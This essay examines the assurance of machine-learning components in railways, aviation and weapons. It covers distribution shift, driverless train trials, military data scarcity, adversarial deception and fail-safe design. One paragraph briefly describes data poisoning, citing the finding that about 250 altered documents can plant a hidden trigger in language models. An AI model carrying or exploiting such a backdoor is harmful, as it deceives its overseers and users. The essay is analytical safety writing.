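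Many other tasks do not need extreme reliability. A model that forecasts engine wear can be wrong fairly often if mechanics still do their inspections, and one that sorts sonar contacts can raise many false alarms if a diver or a remotely operated vehicle examines each contact, though the same tolerance does not extend to missed mines. For tasks where such errors are tolerable, a few thousand good trials may be enough, and the argument that safety cannot be proved has little force.

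Target recommendation falls between these groups. An army that acts on 10,000 recommendations a year with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would attack about ten wrong targets a year. Testing can in principle show such a rate, but not whether ten wrong attacks a year are acceptable. The 3,000 or so trials would also have to match the conditions in which the army will use the system, and armies often fight in places where they have collected little data.

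## Conditions the training data did not contain, by chance or by an enemy's design

Developers measure a learned component's error rate on examples held back from training, and assume that inputs in service will resemble those examples. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain this assumption to military readers in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. They warn that a model still produces an answer for an input far from anything in its training data, and often nothing in the answer shows that it is a guess.

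Operating conditions are the range of places, weather, traffic and inputs for which developers claim the assumption holds. *Safe.trAIn*, an account of a driverless-train project by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, also includes whatever must be absent for the system to work safely. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen outside the stated conditions, as when a system approved for summer is used in snow, or inside them, as when the approval covers rain but the training images show only drizzle.

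Suppose an obstacle detector misses 1% of obstacles in clear weather and 30% in fog. If 1% of the test cases involve fog, the measured miss rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 1.3%. In a month when 40% of the cases involve fog, the actual miss rate rises to 12.6%, although nobody has changed the detector. A railway that knows the miss rate for fog can slow its trains in fog. If the test set contained no fog, the railway doesn't have that figure and may not know it needs one.

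### Nature and an opponent

Fog, dirt, animals and building sites can all disrupt a learned component, but they occur independently of its weaknesses. A large, well-chosen sample therefore gives a fair estimate of how often they will cause errors. An opponent looks for the weaknesses, so the error rate in that sample is not a reliable guide to the error rate under attack.

A test estimates the model's average error rate, Σ p(x)·e(x), where p(x) is how often input x occurs and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. An opponent can change p by choosing, from the inputs he can produce, one that the model gets wrong and presenting it every time.

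A recogniser might fail on one in a million of the images it is ordinarily given. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about three million trials without an error. An opponent with a copy of the model could run ten million such images through it overnight and expect to find about ten that fail. If he can reproduce one of them in the field, the failure rate against his vehicles approaches 100%, even though the testers made no mistake. Their figure still applies when nobody interferes, but it sets no upper limit on the failure rate when someone does. That rate depends on what the opponent can produce and how soon the defender notices.

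An opponent may not need a copy of the model or any technical knowledge to defeat it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how engineers spent days training a detector to recognise approaching Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The detector had learned what walking people look like, so it missed even a moving box, which a human sentry would have noticed.

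Opponents also fool human sentries and programmed machines. In 1944 the Allies used inflatable tanks and false radio traffic to mislead German commanders about where the invasion would come. But people differ in what fools them, whereas every copy of a learned model has the same weaknesses.

### From a fenced metro to a battlefield

A metro operator controls almost everything that enters the tunnel. Thomas and Conrad (2025) conclude in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that driverless metros are therefore a poor reference for trains on open lines, and that only some of the metros' safety objectives apply to those trains.

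Controlled airspace is less closed. Controllers keep aircraft apart and pilots follow common procedures, but nobody controls birds or storms, and people on the ground can interfere with radio signals. An open railway line follows a fixed, mapped path, but anyone can enter its surroundings. Most people who cause danger there are not trying to defeat the train's sensors, though vandals and saboteurs sometimes are. It also matters how busy the surroundings are. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, ranks projects, including Rio Tinto's AutoHaul, by how constrained their surroundings are. AutoHaul's driverless ore trains cross thinly populated country in Western Australia.

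On a battlefield, neither side controls the surroundings, and each tries to surprise the other. Passing a test on an open railway would show that a learned component copes with much of what nature and careless people do, but little about how it copes with an enemy.

### Germany's driverless regional train

The safe.trAIn project tried to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train. Siemens and 16 partners took part, with a budget of €23 million, according to RailTarget's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies*. The project ended on 31 March 2025, and its products included a safety architecture, a virtual test field and two specifications for AI in rail, according to *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025). No driverless train ran; the partners developed the system as a concept and validated it virtually, according to DIN's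 *safe.trAIn*.

The system had to detect people on the track and obstacles heavy enough to hurt passengers, such as trees, rocks and cars. The team wanted it to be "overall as good as driver", in the words of Zeller, a Siemens engineer. Because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, they set a limit per encounter instead of per hour:

probability of failure on demand = missed obstacles / all obstacles present ≤ 1%

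About 300 independent encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but only if they represent the encounters the train will have in service.

It is hard to compare a detector precisely with a driver. Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Drivers may still have seen the obstacle in the other 70%, since a train at speed often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. That 70% therefore measures something different from a detector's 1% miss rate, and a train with a perfect detector in its cab would need the same distance to stop.

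The safety argument rests partly on redundancy. Cameras and laser scanners (lidar) feed several detectors, some learned and some conventional, and the system compares their results with a map. The designers chose different sensors and methods so that a single cause would be less likely to make them all fail. They also relied on careful development, testing with real and simulated data, and experts who examined why the networks produced their outputs. In service, monitors would check for objects outside the train's operating conditions. Fraunhofer IKS built one such monitor, PROWL, which in demonstrations flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box that were not on its list of known objects.

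The team listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels and overfitting, to organise the evidence. In the method set out in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), engineers derive specific goals for the train from each concern, turn the goals into requirements they can check, and gather evidence that the design meets them. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) found suitable methods for many of the concerns but acknowledged that setting the pass marks often takes expert judgement.

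They could not show that the project had dealt with four of the concerns:

- The gap between synthetic and real data. Researchers can measure it in some ways, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows how to rule out the danger.
- Rare and awkward cases. The team would have needed a way to find them within the operating conditions, and a dependable detector for situations missing from the training data.
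- Uncertainty. The project did not address how to keep the different kinds of uncertainty low enough or monitor them in service.
- Data drift, meaning gradual change in what the sensors see. Methods for detecting it exist, but the team did not apply them to the train.

All four problems concern inputs that the training data represented badly or not at all. The German TÜV organisations in the consortium, which inspect and certify equipment, assessed the concept, but a train operator would still need answers to these problems before asking for approval.

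The team set aside a related concern, concept drift, in which the thing to be recognised changes. They expected obstacles to stay much the same, since "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". That assumption is reasonable for a railway, but an army cannot make it about enemy vehicles.

### The Dutch stabling trial

In the Netherlands, a train drove itself with a safety driver on board. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, describe 49 runs between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. Stabling means parking empty trains between services. The national operator, NS, and the manufacturer, CAF, converted a passenger train so that it could leave a yard, run about eight kilometres along a busy main line, stop at stations, and couple to another train. It carried no passengers and in all covered about 392 km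 under automatic control in 9 hours and 45 minutes.

A learned detector looked for people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops in images from a pair of cameras. A second learned model estimated where the track ran. Conventional logic then stopped the train for an object on the track or within half a metre of it, and slowed the train for one up to 1.5 metres away. If the cameras or the positioning system failed, the train braked and remained stopped until they recovered.

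In the first week of running, the safety driver intervened several times, including on approaches to obstacles. After the engineers fixed these problems, the train stopped at least 15 metres short of buffer stops and other trains, and nobody recorded a missed obstacle. Its mistakes were on the cautious side, such as slowing for people standing behind the safety line on a platform.

The testers ran every test in daylight and mostly in dry weather, with no planned breakdowns. They ran the moving obstacle tests at 20 km/h. To represent a person on the track, they used an adult-sized mannequin in a reflective vest in at least ten runs. Ten independent successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detector misses fewer than about 26% of such mannequins. The detector had no category for a fallen tree or a cow. The developers had trained it on 8,835 images and checked it on 600 more,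 all from the same train and the same series of tests, so its score on the 600 is weak evidence of how it would perform on a different line or in a different season.

The cameras reliably detected a person at 50 metres and a train at 70. Braakman and colleagues calculate the stopping distance by assuming one second for the system to react, then full braking at 1.1 m/s². The train stops in about 50 metres from 34 km/h and in 247 metres from 80 km/h. They give the trial's top speed as 125 km/h in some passages and 80 km/h in another. At either speed, the train could not have stopped in time after the system detected a person on the main line, so safety there depended on signalling, protected crossings and the staff on board. The team suggests a limit of 30 km/h on those stretches, or trackside sensors with a longer range.

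The researchers conclude that the functions work together on a real railway but that the system is not ready for operational use. The system missed no obstacles in the trial, but the trial did not include night, snow or breakdowns, so this result does not extend to those conditions.

### Why military data are scarce

A railway can collect images on the line where its trains will run, but an army often cannot visit the place where it will fight or obtain the enemy's equipment to photograph. Wars are also rare, and armies classify much of what their sensors record.

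The small size of a recent European image collection shows the difficulty. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, filmed at one site in France and one in Norway. The images come from STORE, a European Defence Fund project whose partners include TNO, Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, and only the partners may use them. COCO, the public collection on which developers trained most of the detectors in the study, has 328,000 images of everyday objects.

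Ukraine is an exception. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a non-profit Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of drone video from the front since 2022. The footage is plentiful and realistic, but it comes from one war, and parts of it quickly become outdated. In spring 2024, for example, Russian crews began driving tanks under improvised metal shells that hid their familiar outline. Outdated data can mislead targeting even when no model has misread an image, as it did in the strike on Minab in Iran.

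Learning assurance, the civil aviation process for producing evidence about data, training and testing, depends on knowing the operating conditions. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space used two hypothetical systems to examine how well the process fits military products. One helps a tanker aircraft locate an F-15 or F-16 that has come to refuel. The other finds tanks, artillery, airfields and other targets in infrared images from a drone.

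They found that developers could apply the steps of the civil process to both systems, but might not get the information that the steps require. If the customer keeps a mission secret, the manufacturer may describe the wrong operating conditions. It will then collect the wrong data and test against the wrong requirements, and the system could still pass every check. Secrecy also leaves fewer real images for checking whether the description is right. An enemy can also use decoys and infrared jammers against the target recogniser, and conditions can change so fast that its model goes out of date.

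De Cacqueray and colleagues propose involving the customer in training, generating synthetic images, training on deliberately misleading examples and updating the model often. The safe.trAIn team, however, could not show that synthetic images were close enough to real ones. Frequent updates conflict with certification, because each new version needs fresh evidence and possibly a new approval, and the draft civil standard does not cover models that keep learning in use. For the misleading examples, De Cacqueray and colleagues would put decoys in 10% of the training images and 40% of the images for testing robustness, but they can include only kinds of decoy that somebody has thought of.

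The three engineers' target recogniser receives a low design assurance level, E, as does the reconnaissance system that Sridhar and colleagues put at level D. The engineers still recommend the full learning process to make the recogniser effective. A manufacturer that did only what level E requires would do much less.

### Measured drops in target recognition

Liezenga and colleagues tested whether civilian training data could make up for the shortage. They ran eight families of widely used detectors on the STORE images. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van, but the best family still reached an average precision of only about 30%. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.) Retraining on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results for images taken from the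 air but worsened them for images taken from the ground.

The team concludes that training on military images is still crucial. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they used the STORE images for testing and not for training. The experiment also does not separate the effect of unfamiliar data from the difficulty of small, half-hidden objects, which would be hard to detect even after training on military images.

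Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground through cloud and darkness. Researchers have tested vehicle recognition on a public set of these images, called MSTAR, for more than 25 years, and modern networks identify its ten military vehicles about 99% of the time. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each picture, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the ground on which each vehicle stood.

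Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained the networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory, a city and woodland.

| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

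Random guessing would give 2.5% accuracy. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight percentage points, but it remained low, so the background explains only part of the drop. SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better, with 16.8% accuracy on whole images from the new scenes.

Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. When Shaya trained networks at some downward angles and tested them at others, average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding training images at the test angle for most vehicles made the network worse at recognising the few that had none. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few vehicles fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, because the network mostly mistook them for vehicles it knew from that angle. Armies have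 the same kind of imbalance in their data, with plenty of pictures of their own vehicles and few of the enemy's or of local civilians'.

This result comes from one preprint by one author, and the networks had to tell apart models of civilian vehicle. Confusing two makes of van matters less than confusing a van with a missile launcher, so 22.8% is not an estimate of a fielded weapon's accuracy. The size of the drop is still informative, because a developer who had tested only in familiar scenes would have reported 96.8%.

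### What an opponent can do

Decoys and camouflage are the oldest methods of deception. A decoy makes a system detect a target where there is none, and camouflage hides a real one. Both work on people and on programmed seekers. Retraining a learned recogniser to counter them can harm civilians. If fighters hide in delivery vans and developers retrain the model to catch them, the model may also flag more vans that carry only parcels.

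An opponent can also manipulate inputs so that they mislead the model while looking harmless to a person. Someone with access to the model can search for changes to an image that increase the model's error. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign, and their road-sign classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign. Such effects often weaken with distance and angle. The researchers also had full knowledge of the classifier, which an enemy would usually lack, though an enemy can capture a drone and study its software. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) includes manipulated inputs and electronic jamming among the disturbances that radar recognition has to withstand.

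Data poisoning happens before the system enters service. An attacker slips altered examples into the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular signal appears. Ordinary tests will not reveal the fault because they don't contain the signal. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 altered documents could plant such a fault in language models of very different sizes. The fault only made the models produce gibberish, and a target recogniser learns from different material, but the result suggests that a large training set gives little protection by itself. Armies that are short of data can fill the gaps with public images, but they do not control the sources of those images.

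Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Both also work against systems without learned components, as the aviation and rail industries have found.

### Interference with aircraft and trains

Airliners now regularly fly through areas where armies or others interfere with satellite navigation. The International Air Transport Association reported a 220% rise in signal losses between 2021 and 2024. In April 2024, interference forced two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, to turn back. The airline suspended the route for a month while the airport arranged an approach that did not need satellite signals. Most flights continue despite interference because crews can use inertial instruments, ground beacons and help from controllers.

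Spoofing is harder to handle than a lost signal, because the receiver still reports a position. False positions have triggered ground-collision warnings in aircraft at cruising altitude. The warning computer follows its rules correctly, but its input is wrong. Crews who often hear these false warnings may hesitate when one is real.

In August 2023, attackers in Poland used a railway safety function to stop trains. Polish trains carried an analogue radio system called "radio-stop", which let railway staff halt every train within range in an emergency but could not check who was sending the command. On 25 and 26 August, someone sent the command without authority and stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin. More incidents followed elsewhere. Nobody was hurt, because a train that stops under a valid emergency procedure is in a safe condition.

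These cases show that programming a system by hand does not protect it against an opponent. The harm was limited because aircraft had independent ways to navigate and the false command to the trains could only stop them. A false input to a target recogniser could lead an army to attack the wrong people. An independent second source helps only if the same deception does not also affect it.

### Jamming and drone guidance in Ukraine

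Jamming is also one of the strongest practical reasons to delegate more to machines. A pilot flies a typical small attack drone in Ukraine by radio, watching the view from its camera. Jammers near the target, or low hills, can break the link in the last seconds. The drone then drifts or crashes, possibly into something the pilot did not mean to hit.

Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with onboard guidance. In the simpler version, the pilot selects a target on the screen and a computer tracks that patch of the image for the last few hundred metres. Under the US definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon. Tracking is easier than recognition because the computer only has to follow one object for a few seconds, in conditions the pilot can see. Distribution shift is therefore less likely to cause harm, though smoke or a similar vehicle nearby can still mislead the computer.

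Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If that is right, an army needs far fewer drones for each target, and fewer of them fly out of control.

These figures should be treated with caution because they rest largely on what Ukrainian developers and officials say, without published counts of launches and hits. Companies that sell guidance modules also benefit from high figures. "Success" might mean reaching the target, striking it or destroying it, and pilots may save the better drones for clear targets in good weather. The starting point is uncertain too. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London wrote in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed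 to reach their targets, which puts the success rate without guidance at 20–40%. Depending on the figures used, the improvement ranges from less than double (from 40% to 70%) to eightfold (from 10% to 80%). Some improvement is plausible, because the guidance addresses a known cause of failure.

Drones can also avoid jamming without onboard guidance by trailing a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands. Both armies have flown many of these drones since 2024. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact. Jamming is therefore a reason to delegate control mainly where a cable is impractical.

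A drone that searches for targets by itself after losing contact is the harder case. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and select targets using an onboard computer. Such a drone must recognise targets in whatever landscape it reaches, while people are trying to deceive it. The success rates Bondar reports do not cover that task. They count successful attacks but not how often a drone struck something its operator would have rejected.

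## Whether a failing system can stop safely

Designers largely decide in advance what equipment will do when it fails, and the simplest choice is to put it into a safe state, in which it harms nobody. A train that loses its signalling brakes, and the passengers wait. An airliner at cruising height cannot stop and must keep flying until it can land. An air-defence battery can stop firing, but that is not always safe either. It can kill people by firing at a friendly aircraft, but it can also let people die by holding fire when a real missile is coming in.

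### Fail-safe, fail-operational, and neither

A fail-safe design makes likely faults lead to a safe state. On most trains, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. An aircraft's flight controls need a fail-operational design, which has enough spare equipment to keep working after a fault.

Spare equipment usually works by voting. When two sensors disagree, the system can tell that one is wrong but not which, so it needs a third to let the majority overrule the odd one out. If each sensor independently fails on one flight in 10,000, the chance that at least two of the three fail on the same flight is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if even 1% of each sensor's failures affect all three at once, the chance of losing them together is 10⁻⁶, more than 30 times higher. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure a Lufthansa Airbus's angle to the airflow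 froze at similar readings. The computers rejected the third, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

Three copies of one learned model would vote even less usefully, which is why Germany's safe.trAIn design combined different sensors and methods.

For some functions neither approach is enough. In February 1991 a timing error in a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had grown to a third of a second after 100 hours of continuous running. The battery searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud missile and did not fire. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot batteries fired on allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

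Better sensors reduce both errors, but some contacts will remain ambiguous. Let q be the probability that a contact is a missile, M the deaths if a missile gets through, and A the deaths if the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft. Holding fire costs qM lives on average and firing costs (1 − q)A, so firing costs fewer lives only if

q > A / (A + M)

If a contact could be either a missile that would kill 20 people or a fighter with two aboard, firing leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire only when the probability of a missile is above 9%. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner carrying 200, the threshold is 91%. This calculation leaves out law, morality and the chance that the interceptor misses, but it shows why designers cannot choose one harmless default for every contact.

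Functions other than weapons also have this problem. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues imagine an AI that manages a warship's machinery and finds a fire near a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and floods it with gas, which kills the engineers inside but saves the ship. Waiting might have killed more people, and a human chief engineer might have made the same choice.

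### The Cambrian line, 2017

A system must eventually leave its safe state, and restarting can be more dangerous than stopping. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, drivers get their speed limits from a screen in the cab, and no trackside signs show temporary restrictions. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how seven of these temporary restrictions disappeared.

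Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, equipment on a train requested permission to use track that it had already released to another train. The control computer restarted itself, as it was designed to do in such conflicts. It restarted this way 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from its memory. A second computer should have sent them again, but the part of its program that did this had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

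The same part of the program also updated the signallers' screen, so it kept showing the old restrictions as active. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as their instructions required, found that they matched, and let the trains run. The next morning, three trains passed without anyone reporting a problem. A fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported the fault.

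Nobody was hurt, but the speed restrictions existed to give people at level crossings time to see a train coming. At 80 km/h they had three-eighths of the intended time, for example six seconds instead of 16.

On a similar French line, the supplier had moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. It could have done the same in Wales but considered the signallers' check sufficient, without noticing that the check depended on the same software as the upload. "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed," Simon French, the chief inspector, said in RAIB's statement on the case.

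### Fort Totten, 2009

On Washington's metro, a train stopped safely by design and then became an obstacle. The metro detects trains with track circuits, which send a signal through the rails of each block of track. If the signal reaches the receiver, a relay marks the block as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the relay marks the block as occupied. A power cut has the same effect, so it stops trains instead of letting them collide.

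The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the crash to a track circuit that failed unsafely. Five days before the crash, technicians had replaced a component near Fort Totten station and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. At that power, an unwanted oscillation leaked through the equipment racks into the receiver and imitated the real signal. From then on, the circuit reported its section of track as empty even when a train was on it.

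For five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train, but the trains had enough momentum to roll through. On 22 June a train entered the block at only about 25 mph because of congestion. The system sends speed commands only to trains it detects, so this one received none, defaulted to zero and stopped. The train behind it then received a command to run at 55 mph. By the time its operator could see the stationary train round the curve, it was too late to brake, and she and eight other people died in the collision.

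The control software did not compare trains' current positions with their earlier ones, so it did not treat a vanished train as an error. After two near-collisions in 2005, the metro had developed a test that would have found the fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The metro suspended automatic train operation after the crash, as RF Globalnet (2025) reports, and began to restore it only in December 2024. Trains could keep running in the meantime because operators could drive them by hand.

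### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the airflow. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it expected crews to treat any malfunction as a runaway tail trim, a problem already familiar to them.

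On 29 October 2018, a replacement sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with the trim switches, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did not correct enough. All 189 people aboard died. The day before, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the tail's electric motor.

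Boeing then told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight just after take-off. The crew switched off the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

An airliner has to keep flying, but it can fly without MCAS, so that function has a safe state, which is off. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Designers can therefore look for a safe state for each function, even when the machine as a whole has none.

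### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes two cases from the invasion of Iraq. In one, on 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system that identifies friendly aircraft did not correct the mistake. A person had to approve the shot and did, and both airmen died. A British military inquiry later found that the Patriot's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

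Commanders then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one battery displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare to engage. But it was still in automatic-fire mode, so it fired immediately, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Standby was the closest the batteries had to a safe state, but they could not stay in it with a missile apparently on the way. As on the Cambrian line, the danger came when people took the system out of its safe state.

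The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war. There were 60 batteries and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the error rate was tiny as a share of all friendly aircraft that came within range. An army could report either rate, but the lower one would do little to reassure pilots.

### Programmed failures and learned components

Engineers wrote the rules for all of these systems, so the accidents are not evidence against machine learning. Most of the causes were poor requirements, bad sensor data, checks that shared a fault with what they checked, and neglected maintenance. A learned component would be vulnerable to the same problems, including bad data from a miscalibrated sensor like Lion Air's.

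The accidents also do not suggest that learned components would be equally safe. A safe state is useful only if something detects the failure, and a learned detector that misses a person usually reports no fault. Learned components are also harder to repair. After the Cambrian incident, the supplier's engineers rebuilt the system in a laboratory and found the part of the program that had failed, although staff had deleted the data that would have confirmed why. Engineers can retrain a faulty network, but they usually cannot find and correct a single faulty rule.

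McDermid and colleagues want designers to plan for misclassifications as they would for a broken part. They also want designers to plan what the system does outside its operating conditions when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

### Speed and coupling

Weapons can also differ from trains in how quickly one failure leads to the next. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are a normal product of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled system one failure triggers another before anyone can intervene.

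His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the relief valve was open. The reactor had shut itself down early, but its core still gave off heat and needed cooling, so the shutdown alone did not make it safe.

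Machines with different owners can also be coupled. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost almost 10% in minutes, after an automatic sale triggered reactions from other trading programs. Investigators still dispute how much of the fall was due to market manipulation. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that nobody can call a halt in a war. Opposing forces with automatic defences could fire on each other before either commander understood what had started it, and neither side could have tested its weapons against the other's secret software.

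### Scharre's argument for a person as fail-safe

Scharre accepts, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon works lawfully in most conditions, and asks what happens when it fails. His argument runs as follows:

1. Complex, tightly coupled systems eventually fail in ways their designers did not predict, and an enemy will try to make them fail.
2. The harm depends on how destructive the weapon is, how many targets it can attack, how far it can travel, and how long it takes a person to correct it.
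3. When a person must approve each attack, that person can stop after the first mistake.
4. Identical weapons share the same flaws, so many can fail at once.
5. An autonomous weapon can therefore do much more damage than an equivalent semi-autonomous one, even if it fails less often.

He illustrates this with anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen. The Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on its first target. A reusable autonomous drone with the same seeker could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Suppose 50 such drones carry four missiles each and share a flaw that has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in an operation. The expected number of wrong attacks is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. If a semi-autonomous version were ten times as likely to fail, but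 its operators stopped after one wrong attack, the expected number would be 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. In the Tornado case, the person's approval did not prevent the mistake, but people did stop the batteries afterwards. That supports Scharre's claim that people limit the damage, but only where they can see the result and still communicate with the weapon. He concedes that people may be too slow against a mass attack by missiles or rockets. His comparison also assumes that a semi-autonomous version is available, but under heavy jamming the alternative may be a different weapon or no attack.

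The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says the risk of weapons killing their own side faster than people can intervene gives armed forces a self-interested reason, besides concern for civilians, to keep people involved in the decision.

### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, crews launched and landed jets on a crowded deck, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a hazard. The researchers attributed the safety record to constant training, overlapping checks, quick reporting of small errors and a willingness to let whoever knew most about a problem decide. On this view, Perrow underestimated what good organisations can do.

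The Fort Totten crash supports the reply. The hidden path through the equipment racks is the kind of interaction Perrow described, but the metro had already received a warning and developed a test. The NTSB blamed the crash partly on the metro's lack of a safety culture. Even Three Mile Island had a precedent. In 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

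The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability theory to do better but found more support for Perrow's, because secrecy and organisational self-interest had kept the armed forces from learning from near-accidents. But Perrow's theory predicts only that an accident will happen eventually, so 40 years without a disaster would not refute it. It also gives no accident rate that a regulator could compare with a limit.

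Delegating a carrier crew's work to machines could make it less reliable, because much of the crew's reliability comes from people noticing small oddities and improvising. An army can keep engineers to investigate every near miss between missions, but an autonomous weapon has nobody aboard to do this during a mission. High reliability also depends on frequent practice, and most weapons spend years in storage before a war.

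### When uncrewed craft lose contact

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, observe that traditional safety methods assume either repeatable behaviour or an operator who reduces the risk. An uncrewed boat controlled by machine learning may have neither. Stopping after a fault works less well at sea than on a railway, because a boat without power drifts and no signalling system holds back the traffic around it.

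US Navy tests off California in 2025 showed that an uncrewed boat can still be dangerous after it stops. In May, more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and idled, as their fail-safe required, according to a Wall Street Journal report that November. They became hazards to other vessels, and sailors had to tow them in. Anduril, which supplied the software, said that such failures were a normal part of development. In a July test, Reuters reported, one boat stalled, and a second hit its side and vaulted over its deck. In another incident, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error.

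An uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link typically follows a stored plan, such as flying home or circling until the link returns. In August 2010 a software fault kept a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter from following its plan, and it flew 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before controllers recovered it. The plan also depends on accurate position data, and a jammer that breaks the link may block satellite navigation too, disabling both remote control and the backup. Because nobody is aboard, operators can crash the aircraft deliberately, an option airlines lack, but this is safe only over empty ground or water.

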